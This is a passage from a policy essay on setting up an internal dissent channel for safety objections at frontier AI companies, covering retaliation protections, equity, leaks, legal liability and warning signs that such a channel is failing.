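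The estimate is more useful for judging how much staff time the channel would take. If three reviewers each spent five days on each of 18 cases, they would use 270 working days. That is a little more than one employee works in a year, and a company of 3,000 people can spare it.

### Objections to the idea

Federal agencies usually need a reason to fire someone, and inspectors general can investigate reprisal from outside the chain of command. AI developers have neither safeguard. Katyal thought that dissent was only part of what a good bureaucracy needs, and that people who fear unfair dismissal act with "excess caution." A company can't recreate the civil service, but its board could hire an outside investigator whom executives can't dismiss. A company's promise not to retaliate might even be stronger than the State Department's if it were written into a contract, because employees could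 sue over a breach, whereas a Secretary can probably rewrite the department's manual. The contract would have to keep such disputes out of private arbitration. Meta enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company, according to Transformer.

Dismissal is more frightening for employees of AI developers because they are paid largely in shares earned over several years, and they can lose the unearned shares if they lose their jobs. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that legislation doesn't explicitly protect this kind of pay, although there is precedent for compensating employees for lost equity in some cases. A company could promise that employees who file an objection will still receive any shares due within a year of filing, unless the outside investigator finds serious misconduct.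 Somebody who expected to be fired might file an objection just to keep the shares, so the promise should cover only objections that the auditors accept as genuine. Such a rule would have been hard to apply to OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, because the two sides disagree about whether there was any misconduct.

Executives also worry about leaks, but an internal channel need not send anything outside the company. Without one, a worried employee has few lawful places to take a secret. LawAI explains that a 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect a dissenter who suspects no violation. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel before they approached the press. This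 doesn't prove that a good channel prevents leaks, because reporters don't meet the people whose companies listened to them, but it suggests that a bad channel causes some.

Company lawyers may have a better reason to dislike a dissent channel. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that if a company knew about potential harms and failed to respond appropriately, evidence of this may establish negligence in a later lawsuit. A file of overridden objections could be such evidence. However, a good written answer to an objection can also help defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Much of the evidence would exist anyway in emails and chat messages, but without the executive's reasons. A company that expects to override most objections still has a legal incentive not to collect them.

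OpenAI treats ordinary discussion as the best place for most safety concerns, and it is probably right. But nobody in a meeting or a chat thread has to answer a junior colleague by a certain date. Some researchers will say they don't need a formal channel because they already argue openly with their managers. If debate is as open as they believe, staff will seldom use the channel and it will take little work to run. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a safety culture as one that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it, and warns that an organization can't install such a culture like a component. A company should not expect a dissent channel to create one.

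The procedure in the example would give competitors little chance to get ahead, because it fits into the three weeks before the launch and lets the executive go ahead by signing. Competition is more likely to make the signature routine. An executive who thinks that a month's delay would give the market to a rival can find reasons to accept almost any risk. The channel would record those reasons, but it couldn't remove the competitive pressure, which is why the employees behind Pacing the Frontier went to the government.

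The hardest objection to answer is that the channel would pacify critics, as Gurman says the State Department's did. *I Will Make the Treaty* (2014), a law journal article, warns that officials can use the Dissent Channel to neutralize opposition by "quarantining dissent within the bureaucracy." A researcher who has had a polite hearing may be less likely to resign, call a regulator or sign an open letter. The company should promise that people who use the channel keep every right they have to go outside it. It should also publish results, so that staff can see whether objections change anything. Neither step would stop executives who want the channel only to placate staff. Such executives could, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, have the company log a challenge only after the decision, so that the record shows that someone heard the dissent "rather than that it could have changed anything."

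### Signs that a channel is failing

Staff and directors could notice most of these problems without waiting for an accident:

- Nobody files an objection for a year or more, although anonymous surveys show that many employees disagreed with recent launches.
- The office that receives objections rejects most of them on procedural grounds, as the FDA's drug center did.
- Rulings come after launches, or managers keep finishing safety findings too late for anyone to challenge them.
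- Executives sign an acceptance of risk every time. They may be right in any one case, but if they never change a decision in ten or twenty cases, the signature has probably become a formality.
- Written answers restate the original finding and don't address the objection.
- People who object get worse ratings or leave sooner than colleagues in similar jobs. With so few users, the figures could take years to show a pattern, so the outside investigator should also interview each of them privately.
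- Employees resign or go to the press over disputes that they never took to the channel, or that they took there without getting a reasoned answer.
- The company publishes figures for a year or two and then stops.
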